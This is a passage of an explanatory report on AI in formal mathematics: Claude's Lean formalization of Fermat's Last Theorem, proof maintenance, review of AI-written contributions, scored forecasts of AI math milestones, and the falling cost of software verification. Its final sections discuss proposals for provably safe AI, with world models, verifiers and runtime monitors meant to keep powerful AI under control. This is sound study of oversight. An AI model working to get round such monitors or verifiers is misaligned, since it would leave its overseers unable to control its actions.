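|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa | People | People | About three weeks |
| Equational Theories Project | Laws listed by program, hard cases planned by people | Mostly conventional automation | Months |
| Prime number theorem | People | Gauss, finishing a human project | Three weeks |
| Sphere packing, 8 dimensions | People | Gauss, filling gaps | Days |
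| Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude, following a published exposition | Claude | 11 days |

The reported times cover different amounts of work, since some start only after people have prepared the ground.

### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

Claude's first attempts at Fermat failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University.

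Prove2Me resembles a blueprint that the agents extend as they go. Each unit, called a card, is one theorem statement to be proved later. The platform keeps the cards in a graph, so an agent can see what to prove next without remembering the whole project. It stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compiling. It also gives each statement an English description so that agents can find and reuse it.

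The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it in 11 days* overstates the platform's role by calling it the only thing that changed between failure and success. The successful run also had a new system for coordinating the agents, and it reused work from the failed attempts, which supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding generated boilerplate.

AI agents did nearly all of the formalizing of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and commented on priorities, with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". But the agents started from a great deal of human work. They had a published exposition of Wiles's argument and all of Mathlib, and they adapted 106 files from two human-led projects, including Imperial's. Buzzard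 was already 99.9% confident in Wiles's proof, and the result did little to increase that.

The agents also had to write tens of thousands of intermediate statements, some of which were false. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before anyone worked on it. One reviewing agent passed a false lemma because it had checked one case with only a general argument, and another agent found the counterexample by computing that case.

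Late on the last day, an agent realised it had wrongly approved a different lemma. The lemma assumed that if two maps agree after multiplication by a number r, they were equal to begin with. This fails, as it does on a 12-hour clock, where doubling 1 o'clock and doubling 7 o'clock both give 2 o'clock. The agent decided to post a correction about an hour and a half before the proof was complete. Claude chose most of the published excerpts, and Anthropic has not independently checked the mathematics in them, so they show how the agents worked but not how often reviews failed.

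Prove2Me checked each card assuming that the cards it relied on were true. If two cards relied on each other, both could pass without either being proved. Anthropic therefore recompiled everything outside the platform and checked that the dependency graph contained no cycles.

The Claude run produced about six billion tokens of output, or roughly 570 for each line that wasn't boilerplate. Even at a generous 40 tokens a line, more than nine tenths of the output never became finished code and must have gone into reasoning, messages and failed attempts. The Next Web priced the output at $300,000, using the public price of a comparable model, but that estimate leaves out the text the agents read, which AI companies also charge for. By comparison, Buzzard's grant provides £1 million for five years of work on his project, including things the Claude run didn't attempt, such as foundational number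 theory for Mathlib.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish rebuilding a formal proof from rerunning the process that produced it. Anyone with a big enough computer can rebuild the Fermat proof, but outsiders can't rerun the process because it used an internal model. A smaller experiment would be easier to repeat. In it, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me, and took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

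### Why proofs break when a library changes

A change to Mathlib can break a proof even when nobody has renamed a lemma. Suppose its contributors changed the definition behind `even_plus_even` to

```lean
def IsEven (a : Nat) := ∃ b, a = b + b
```

Mathlib itself defines even numbers this way. The theorem is still true, but its old proof now fails. After `rw [hw1, hw2]`, the goal is `w1 + w1 + (w2 + w2) = w1 + w2 + (w1 + w2)`. The last line, `rw [Nat.mul_add]`, fails because the goal contains no product to expand.

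One repair is to replace that line with `omega`, a tactic for simple whole-number arithmetic. A model can propose such a patch from Lean's error message, as Baldur's repair model did in Isabelle for proofs that had never worked. A proof that broke in an update should be easier to repair, since most of it is usually still right. Agents now also find such errors as they write. During the Fermat run, Lean reported an "Ambiguous term". Claude traced the error to Mathlib's use of the name Gamma for both a classical function and a family of matrix groups, and planned to write the full name instead.

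Pumpkin Pi, a 2021 tool by Talia Ringer and colleagues, repairs Rocq proofs without using a model to guess new ones. It applies when a library replaces a type with an equivalent one, meaning that values can be converted in both directions without losing anything. The tool takes the proof term that the kernel checks and replaces every part that refers to the old type with its counterpart for the new one. In one example, swapping the two cases in the definition of a list broke proofs by induction, which handled the cases in the old order. The method can't help if a library deletes a lemma or adds a hypothesis to it, because then there may be no equivalence to use.

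Authors can also write proofs that break less often. If `omega` had followed `exists w1 + w2` in the original proof, the proof would have survived the new definition unchanged. But `omega` does more computing than `rw`, and the extra computing adds up in a large library.

Compile time and maintenance matter most for the largest machine-written proofs. The Next Web reports that Buzzard found the Fermat code takes nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib. Keeping such code current with Lean's monthly releases means recompiling it and repairing whatever fails.

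Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, two of Mathlib's maintainers, have proposed a separate library for AI-written proofs, called "merely true". The project would stay on the latest versions of Lean and Mathlib, and each update would delete every file that no longer compiled. Agents could then repair the deleted files and put them back. In the blog post *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, which quotes the proposal in full, thequantummilkman would rather keep each broken theorem and replace its proof with `sorry`. That seems better for a development with many layers, because deleting one file at the bottom would also break every file that imports it.

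### Can people reuse millions of machine-written lines?

Reuse worked well within the Fermat project. On the tenth day, Claude took just over two hours to finish a step that the agents had expected to take weeks, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. The final proof uses all but about 800 of the theorems that the agents proved on the platform.

Buzzard took this as evidence that such code is now "robust enough to be built upon". In *FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it*, he notes that Fermat was the last theorem left on a well-known list of 100 challenges for formalizers, drawn up about twenty years ago. Avigad and colleagues expect the code to have little lasting value, but they judge it by a different standard. A later proof can cite a theorem from the Fermat code without anyone reading how Claude proved it, as long as the theorem's statement is right and general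 enough.

Generality may be the bigger obstacle. Mathlib's contributors try to state each result once, as generally as practical, so that the whole library can use it. Anthropic says that Claude proved the deep theorems of Mazur, Ribet, and Langlands and Tunnell only in the special cases that the Fermat argument requires. A mathematician who needs one of them in full can't cite the Fermat version.

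Buzzard's team pays more attention to reusability. It proved that certain spaces in the argument are finite-dimensional, although it could have assumed this result from the 1960s. Buzzard thought it important for key objects in the proof to reach Mathlib, and the team is now moving the main definitions and results there. Rewriting could also make machine-written code more reusable. The much shorter version of the Riemann proof suggests that AI can do part of that work, although shortening a proof doesn't make its lemmas more general.

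### Who reviews the contributions?

Code enters Mathlib only if it compiles, contains no `sorry`, passes automatic tests and has a maintainer's approval, according to the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib*. AI has made the first three requirements much easier to meet, which leaves more work for the maintainers.

Few people maintain formal libraries. In *Growing mathlib*, slides from a seminar in Bonn, Rothgang counts 53 reviewers, including 26 maintainers who can accept contributions. The Next Web reports that Mathlib now has around 3,000 open pull requests (proposed changes), more than 600 of them active in the review queue. If the number of reviewers and maintainers hasn't changed much, there are over 100 open requests per maintainer, though only about a dozen active ones per reviewer.

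Buzzard says Mathlib does not currently accept reviews written by AI. Reviewers are also reluctant to spend time on AI-written submissions because most are poor. Their reluctance is reasonable given how little time they have, but it also affects good submissions, and contributors who expect it have a reason not to mention that they used AI. Niels Voss raised this worry in a September 2025 thread on the Lean community's forum. Others wanted contributors to say when they had used AI, because AI use changes what reviewers look for and what feedback would help the author.

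By January 2026, some contributors were listing Claude or Aristotle as a co-author of their changes. Such labels are easier to apply to a file written entirely by an agent than to work done Kontorovich's way, where the model supplies a theorem's name and the mathematician writes the rest.

The merely-true library would avoid the queue by having no human review. It would automatically merge any contribution that passes its tests, as long as the contributor's account belongs to an identifiable person, laboratory or company. Contributors could also rewrite or delete each other's work. The blogger who quotes the proposal worries that people would have to settle disputes over deletions. One suggested remedy is to accept only changes that improve a score combining code length, style violations and compile time.

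No single score can capture everything maintainers want. A proof of `even_plus_even` that uses `omega` is shorter and more likely to survive an update, but one that uses `rw` is faster to check and shows the reader which law matters. The blogger concedes that users with different aims would want different trade-offs, and that contributors would probably find odd ways to improve any fixed score.

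## How well did forecasters predict the milestones?

Kevin Buzzard's five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem shows how long people in 2024 expected the job to take. Other people have made predictions about AI and mathematics that are specific enough to grade. Most of the early ones are about an olympiad gold medal, and later ones are about the Millennium Prize Problems.

### A challenge and a bet

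Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, announced the IMO Grand Challenge on the Lean community's forum in September 2019 (Lean Zulip, *IMO Grand Challenge*, 2019). The challenge set a target but did not predict when it would be met. Under the rules proposed on its website, an AI would receive each problem in Lean and return a Lean proof that the kernel could check within ten minutes. It would have 4.5 hours for each day's three problems, with no internet access and no partial credit. Its developers would have to release it as open source before the contest began. In 2020 de Moura told Quanta Magazine that Lean would "probably get a zero" if it competed that year.

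The first explicit probabilities came from a November 2021 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano published the numbers in February 2022, just after OpenAI presented the Lean prover by Polu and colleagues, which OpenAI described as "still very far from best-student performance".

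Yudkowsky had objected to the open-source rule, so they dropped it. On the prediction market Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano spelled out the remaining conditions before the 2025 contest:

- The proofs could be in a formal language or in ordinary prose.
- The system had to exist before the contest and finish within 4.5 hours per day.
- It got no partial credit, and its developers couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best.
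- A company could grade its own answers if the grading looked defensible.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores that July with proofs in English. Christiano confirmed the result, and the market resolved to yes.

Christiano was also wrong about how an AI would win gold. He had expected that any gold would probably come from a traditional formal prover such as GPT-f, in a year when the problems happened to suit machines and 28 points were enough. He thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems. This held in 2025, when both companies' models missed the combinatorics problem. That was the "hardest problem" under his definition, which he had given an AI only a 4% chance of solving.

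### Scoring the two forecasts

The Brier rule scores a forecast by the squared distance between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. For the gold medal, o = 1, so Christiano's score is (0.08 − 1)² = 0.846 and Yudkowsky's is (0.16 − 1)² = 0.706.

| Forecast | Score, given that an AI won gold | Score if none had |
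|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| Yudkowsky, 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |
| A coin flip, 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Yudkowsky did better, but both did much worse than someone with no opinion who said 50%. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that superforecasters average 0.081 on the Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard, though that average covers many questions. A forecast of 16% has a better expected score than one of 8% if the event's true chance was above 12%, and one outcome can't establish that.

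Christiano used a different measure, which he called epistemic credit. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a 16% probability, twice Christiano's 8%, so Yudkowsky gained log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit. If no AI had won, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84), about an eighth of a bit. Christiano said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, although he also called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

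Later forecasters had more evidence, but not all of them grew more confident. The market's price was 69% after Google DeepMind's silver-medal result in July 2024, according to *AI achieves silver medal standard*, but had fallen to 45% by 12 July 2025, a few days before the contest. Around then, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that the best general models could solve only two of the six problems on a similar American contest.

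### When the wording decided who was right

Polymarket, another prediction market, covered the same contest under different rules. Its market *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* would pay out if any AI won gold by the end of the year, but it named the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize as the sources for settling it, and neither had a winner. The Grand Challenge required Lean proofs from an open-source system. In Rute's thread on the Lean forum, one participant pointed out that DeepMind's result was neither in Lean nor reproducible. Another noted that nobody had officially fixed the rules and suggested that the committee might relax them.

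"No" last traded at 99.9 cents, in a market with about a million dollars of volume. A trader who correctly foresaw gold-medal scores in 2025 would therefore have made money on Manifold and lost nearly everything on Polymarket. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* had a similar clause, and "Yes" traded there at about 30 cents in spring 2025, so the low price may partly have reflected the rules rather than doubts about AI.

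Traders ran into the same problem a year later. Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* kept both sources, and in June 2026 "Yes" cost 82 cents. Two companies announced perfect scores in July, but by August the price of "Yes" had fallen to between 15 and 22 cents.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, opened its olympiad question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, in March 2021. In early 2022, the median forecast was December 2032. By March 2025 it was 2026, with the middle half of forecasts between 2025 and 2028, and in autumn 2025 it was 15 August 2026. The medals AI systems won in 2025 did not count because the question requires an open-source AI.

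*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* quotes a further condition, that the system must take the most recent olympiad, to limit the chance that it has already seen the problems. The blogger had bet Michael Vassar $500 on the Metaculus terms without the open-source clause, and he appears to have won because of OpenAI's result. In November 2025, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* (Willison, 2025) reported that the open-weight model DeepSeekMath-V2 had reached gold level on the 2025 problems. By then the problems and solutions had been public for four months.

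| Question | Wording that mattered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| IMO Grand Challenge | Lean proofs; open source before the contest; 4.5 hours a day | The 2025 medallists did not qualify |
| Yudkowsky and Christiano | Prose and closed models allowed; 4.5 hours a day; companies could grade themselves | Yes, July 2025 |
| Metaculus | Open source; current year's problems | The 2025 medallists did not qualify |
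| Polymarket, 2025 | Confirmation by the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize | "No" at 99.9 cents |

### Autoformalization and the open-source prize

Christian Szegedy, a former Google researcher, made a bold early case for autoformalization in a 2020 position paper, which argued that it was a promising path to general reasoning. He reportedly set 2029 as his target for a superhuman AI mathematician, then moved it to 2026. "Superhuman mathematician" has no agreed test, so nobody can score this forecast as they can the olympiad bet. He looks close to right on autoformalization, given the Fermat and Stacks Project formalizations of 2026.

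In *About the Prize*, the trading firm XTX Markets says it funds the AIMO Prize to encourage the open development of AI models that can reason mathematically. The main prize is five million dollars for a gold-medal score, but the system must be open source, which excluded Google DeepMind, according to Scientific American's *Google’s AI Can Beat the Smartest High Schoolers in Math*. In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) gave a 17% chance of a win in 2025 and a 32% chance of one in 2026. Nobody seems to have won it in 2025, since a win would have resolved Polymarket's question as "Yes".

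### The Millennium problems

After the Riemann proof in November 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI listed predictions that had been too cautious. Superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute had given a 10% chance that any additional Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. "Additional" presumably means after OpenAI's September claim on the Navier–Stokes equations. Most superforecasters qualify by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US government forecasting tournament, according to the institute's report *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

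The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reproduces a broader question the institute had asked earlier, about the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 or 2040. The Riemann proof plainly fits "substantially help". If it also counts as a solution for the end-of-year question, the 10% forecast has a Brier score of 0.81. If a solution needs the Clay Mathematics Institute's approval, no proof from the autumn could count by December, because Clay requires a two-year wait.

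Understanding AI also reports that Terence Tao recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050. It paraphrases him in half a sentence, so he may have meant only a rough guess. The date was 24 years too late. Tao's earlier forecasts did better. In December 2025 he told Live Science, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that within a few years AI would sweep through the literature and solve thousands of conjectures, a few of them high-profile. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts ten months later. In Patel's March 2026 interview, *Terence Tao*, he expected collaborations between people and AI to dominate mathematics for a lot longer, which fits how Alpöge and Claude worked.

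Understanding AI says that prediction markets gave low odds on Riemann but quotes no figures. Markets on the wider question put the odds at around a quarter to a third:

- Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* stood at 24% in April 2025, for a solution by the end of 2028.
- Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31% in July 2025.
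- On Metaculus, the question by isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, stood at 38% in November 2025.

One trader's reasoning on Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* shows how such numbers could be so low. The seven problems had been open for about 500 years in total, and one had been solved. At that rate, the chance of solving one of the remaining six in seven years would be about 6 × 7/500, or 8%, though the trader wrote 9%. This is a sensible base rate if future mathematicians work at the pace of past ones, but it doesn't account for the possibility that who or what solves the problems will change.

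The founders of Harmonic, the company behind Aristotle, guessed that a Millennium problem would be solved in 2028 or 2029, in a podcast excerpted in *An AI human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem*. That was too late, even though they had a commercial interest in optimism. They were right about the olympiad, for which they guessed 2025 or perhaps 2024.

### Which way the errors ran

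Most forecasts of what AI could do underestimated the pace of progress. Exceptions include Christiano's 4% on the hardest olympiad problem and the 1% chance of a solution before July 2025 that forecasters gave on clearthis and Caracoa's Metaculus question, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*. Forecasts that depended on a committee, a prize or an open-source release were too optimistic at least once, when traders paid 82 cents for the 2026 olympiad market. People probably remember the bias toward slow forecasts as larger than it was, because dramatic successes get more attention than milestones that weren't reached on time.

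The best comparison with other benchmarks comes from a tournament in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions that the organisers checked in 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but that both underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

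| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems with short answers) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The olympiad surprised both groups most. But it is a single event, and the models that won gold wrote English, so it is weak evidence on whether formal proving was hard to predict. Forecasters' dates were also too late outside mathematics. On the Metaculus question *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022), they expected an AI to win gold in the programming olympiad in November 2025, but the question resolved in February 2025.

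### What remains open

Polymarket's 2026 olympiad question closes on 31 December, and the AIMO Prize could still settle it. The open-source question on Metaculus may depend on claims like the one in *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, by Cline, the company behind the coding agent of that name. It reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model with no special olympiad training, reached gold. Cline ran the test itself, and the result would need to satisfy the rule about the current year's problems.

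The Millennium questions are harder to settle because they combine several conditions. Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* requires peer review or the Clay Institute's acceptance, and also limits how much people may contribute. Neither of the autumn's proofs clearly meets these conditions. Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* reports that in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, about 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours while a few mathematicians coordinated them without shaping the mathematics. That looks close to autonomous, but Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* reports that researchers have less confidence in it than in the Riemann proof. The Riemann proof has passed far more checking, but Alpöge supplied the initial strategy.

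OpenAI says it won't claim the Clay prize. Martin Bridson, the Clay institute's president, said of the Riemann prize in December that "we haven't decided", because the rules date from before AI, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* A stricter Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 16 forecasters had a median prediction of July 2036.

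It is too early to judge some forecasts. In September 2026 the Russian mathematician Andrei Sobolevsky predicted in RTVI's *Осталось пять «задач тысячелетия»* that most or all of the five remaining Millennium problems would be solved within five to ten years. He acknowledged that he might be wrong in either direction, and that all five might even be solved by New Year. About two months later, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the five.

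## Can AI make formal verification cheap enough for routine use?

Most of the milestones in those forecasts are theorems of pure mathematics, but a proof assistant can also check theorems about software. Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. Until recently, verification cost so much that few projects outside research attempted it.

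### What verification used to cost

The best-documented case is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. In 2009 its developers completed an Isabelle proof that its 7,500 lines of C code always behave as an abstract specification prescribes. According to their paper, *seL4*, the proof took about 20 person-years, of which about nine went into reusable tools and libraries and 11 into work specific to the kernel. The developers expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years.

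The table converts these figures into a cost per verified line, assuming 220 working days and $200,000 per person-year.

| Work counted | Person-years | Person-days per line | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proof work, including new tools | 20 | 0.59 | $530 |
| Proof work specific to seL4 | 11 | 0.32 | $290 |
| Expected proof work for a similar kernel | 6 | 0.18 | $160 |

These costs were already competitive for critical systems. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, cites a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional certification at a high security level, which gives less assurance than formal verification. Elsewhere the group puts verified high-assurance software at $200 to $400 per line.

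CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, was cheaper. Its creator, Xavier Leroy, reported in 2009 that it took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, about 14% of which were the compiler itself. That comes to roughly $100 per line of compiler on the same assumptions. seL4's website quotes a study in which researchers spent six CPU-years trying to make CompCert produce wrong code. They found none of the optimization bugs they had found in every other compiler they tested.

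An old rule of thumb, usually credited to the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk, is that formalizing one page of a mathematics textbook takes about 40 hours. At that rate, the Stacks Project's 7,654 pages would take 174 person-years, and its pages are harder than most textbooks'. Axiom's agents produced about 2,100 lines of Lean per page. If a page holds 45 lines, the formal version is about 46 times as long as the written one. The Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) calls this ratio the de Bruijn factor, and a reader's comment there reports factors of around 1,000 for some formalizations in complexity theory.

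### Why proof length depends on the specification

Software researchers often quote a similar ratio, lines of proof per line of code. Martin Kleppmann, in *Prediction* (2025), gives the usual figures for seL4 of 23 lines of proof and half a person-day per line of C. In the blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), microkerneldude, a member of the seL4 project, objects that such figures count computer-generated proofs and reusable tools. People wrote about 165,000 of the 200,000 lines of proof, or 22 per verified line of code.

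The blogger's larger objection is that the ratio means little unless we know how much the specification requires. Suppose a program should sort the list [1, 0, 1]. Each row below adds a requirement to those above it.

| Requirement | A wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output has the same length as the input | [1, 0, 1] |
| The numbers are in increasing order | [0, 1, 2] |
| Every number in the output occurs in the input | [0, 0, 1] |
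| Each number occurs as often as in the input | None |

The code is the same in every row, but the proof gets longer. In Lean, the full requirement fits on one line:

```lean
def IsCorrectSort (sort : List Int → List Int) : Prop :=
  ∀ A, (sort A).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort A).Perm A
```

`Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that the numbers are in order, and `Perm` means that the output is a rearrangement of the input.

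Daniel Matichuk and colleagues found in 2015 that proof length grows with the square of the length of the formal statement, so doubling the statement's length quadruples the proof's. Splitting a system into ten equal, independent parts would cut the total proof length to a tenth, but the blogger microkerneldude thinks seL4 can't be split this way because almost every part of the kernel interacts with the others. The rule comes from proofs that people wrote by hand, and microkerneldude warns that it may not hold for automated ones.

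### What machine-written proofs cost now

The October 2026 paper *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, mostly by researchers at Amazon Web Services, describes EasyProver, which uses Anthropic's Fable 5 model without further training. An agent working on a theorem can hand lemmas or alternative approaches to other agents, which can delegate in turn. Each agent returns its results without its failed attempts, so the first agent's memory doesn't fill up. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents.

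EasyProver resolved nearly all the tasks in three of four code-verification benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Earlier results | EasyProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 | 4.9% to 100% | 100% |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | 5.2% to 62.3% | 100% |
| CLEVER | 161 | 11.2% to 54.0% | 79.0% of the 143 tasks that run in its Lean version |
| NTP4VC | 600 | 0% to 3.0% | 99.5% |

NTP4VC consists of verification conditions, the mathematical claims that must hold for a program to meet its specification. EasyProver's developers ran these tests themselves. Their scores count refutations as well as proofs, while most earlier scores count only proofs. This makes little difference on NTP4VC, where EasyProver proved 588 claims and refuted nine.

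The same group then built a harder test, AEGIS. An AI agent wrote Rust programs for competitive programming problems, and the tool Aeneas translated them into Lean. The translations include details that a mathematician would ignore, such as numbers too large for the machine to store and reads past the end of a list. Another agent wrote claims about the programs.

EasyProver had 30 minutes for each of 2,000 claims and proved 52.7% of them. It proved 84.1% of the claims about edge cases but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts. It failed to prove that a 66-line merge sort always finishes without an error, even though merge sort is a standard textbook algorithm. If every attempt had used the full 30 minutes, the average time per successful proof, counting failed attempts, would have been 57 minutes. This figure doesn't measure how much computing a proof takes, because many agents can work in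 parallel.

The cost per line can now be recalculated for machine-written proofs, on three assumptions:

- Each line of code needs 22 lines of proof, as in seL4. The six finished AEGIS proofs that the paper describes in detail needed between four and 21, although most cover only part of what the program should do.
- Each line of proof takes 570 tokens of model output, as in Anthropic's Fermat formalization, excluding boilerplate.
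- A million tokens of output cost $50, the price implied by The Next Web's estimate for the Fermat run.

The result is 22 × 570 × $50 / 1,000,000, or about 63 cents per line of code. This leaves out the text that the model reads, which could easily cost more than the text it writes. Even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, at $63, it would be less than a quarter of the $290 for human proof work.

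A kernel ten times the size of seL4, and just as interconnected, would need about 16.5 million lines of proof under the square rule. That is somewhat longer than Anthropic's Fermat formalization, and the model's output would cost about $470,000. These estimates assume the prover succeeds, but EasyProver left almost half of the AEGIS claims unresolved, and the programs in AEGIS are tiny compared with an operating-system kernel.

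### What remains when proof is nearly free

The seL4 project's records show how much of the total cost would remain.

| Part of the work | What seL4 needed | Effect of nearly free proof |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Part of 30 person-months that also covered design, code and testing | People must still decide what to require |
| Proof | 11 person-years | Most of this cost disappears |
| Modelling the environment | A formal model of C, and assumptions about the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code | Someone must still build the models and check them against reality |
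| Upkeep | From under a week to two person-years per new feature | Repairing proofs becomes cheap, but revising requirements does not |

The developers estimated that a new kernel of this kind would take eight person-years, six of them for proof. If proof took no human effort, the total would fall by three quarters, to two person-years. That is half of what a standard cost model predicts for writing such a kernel without verification.

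AI would help most with proof maintenance when a small code change affects many proofs. When seL4's developers changed how the kernel handles replies between programs, they altered less than 5% of the code, but verifying the kernel again took about a person-year because the change broke rules that the rest of the proof relied on. AI agents could do much of this repair, but a person would still have to decide which new rules the kernel should follow.

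Faster proof also helps people find mistakes in specifications. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in a more detailed one, and about half of them related to bugs. A prover that finds such mistakes in an afternoon would let a team revise its specification many times. It can't reveal a requirement that everybody forgot, though, because the code would still match the specification.

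### Will verification go mainstream?

Kleppmann expects formal verification to become a mainstream part of software engineering. For most systems, he argues, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. AI makes proofs cheaper and produces code faster than people can review it. If a model invents an invalid proof step, the checker rejects it. Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that proof writing could become fully automatic within a few years, and the EasyProver results suggest that it is moving in that direction.

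Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to the specification, but says that writing one is far quicker than writing a proof. In seL4, people wrote 4,900 lines of specification and 165,000 lines of proof. But he wants developers to stop reading AI-written code, just as they already ignore the machine code that compilers produce. For that purpose, the specification should be much shorter than the code. In four of the six verified systems that microkerneldude compares, it is about half as long as the code, and in one it is longer.

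Mistakes in specifications are also common. Harmonic's prover Aristotle resolved 183 goals in VERINA, a benchmark for testing provers, by proving 160 and refuting 23, so about one in eight of these goals was false as written. A true theorem can also cover too little. One AEGIS program sorts the numbers in even and odd positions separately, and its proof adds 307 lines to establish only that the program finishes without an error and that the output has the same length as the input, which is the weakest requirement in the sorting table above. A developer who saw "verified" beside this program could easily assume that more had been proved.

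Kleppmann's argument therefore works best for software with a short or widely reviewed specification, such as compilers, encryption and file formats. For a payroll system, much of the difficulty is in working out the rules, and a formal version of them might be as long as the program. He suggests that AI could translate between formal and everyday language, and calls the risk of losing meaning "manageable". Given the errors AI makes when translating mathematical statements, he seems too optimistic, at least about specifications that nobody reviews.

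### Provably safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a more ambitious use of formal verification in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), arguing that people can control very powerful AI only if its software and hardware provably meet human requirements. Under their proposal, an untrusted AI could write a program and a proof that the program is safe, and people would need to trust only a simple proof checker.

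In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, generalized the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In their scheme, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model.

Suppose an AI controls the water level in a tank that overflows above 10 units. The world model says that a tenth of the water drains away each minute and that the controller can then add at most 1 unit. If the level is x now, the next level is at most

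0.9x + 1

If x is at most 10, the next level is at most 9 + 1 = 10. A tank that starts at 5 therefore never overflows, whatever the AI does. The proof doesn't require anyone to understand the AI, because it covers every action that the model allows.

Suppose the real valve lets in 1.2 units a minute. If the AI keeps the valve open, the tank overflows after 12 minutes. The proof is still valid, but it relied on an incorrect model of the valve.

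In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs concern symbols, so they can't give strong guarantees about the physical world. He wrote that the gravest threats from AI involve systems that are too complex to model and whose starting conditions nobody could measure precisely enough. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for instance, would require a reliable model of the human body. Dickson also doubted that AI would improve such guarantees much before it became dangerous. Recent progress in finding proofs counts against that doubt, but progress in modelling biology or human behaviour does so much less.

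One reply is that a guarantee doesn't need an exact model. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, calls for models that include their own uncertainty. If the tank's model allowed for an inflow of up to 1.2 units a minute, the proof would fail and the engineers would know they needed a bigger tank or a smaller valve. Ammann also proposes monitors that compare observations with the model, and backup controllers. The tank's level would reach 5.7 after the first minute, above the model's maximum of 5.5, so a monitor could close the valve long before the tank overflowed.

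These replies work for tanks and perhaps for power grids, where engineers know which quantities matter. They are much weaker for an AI that talks to millions of people, because nobody has a mathematical definition of manipulation or a model that predicts its effects. Making proofs easier to produce helps mainly with the verifier. It also lets researchers test more candidate specifications and more cautious world models, but it can't supply the facts that a world model needs.

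### Safeguarded AI changes course

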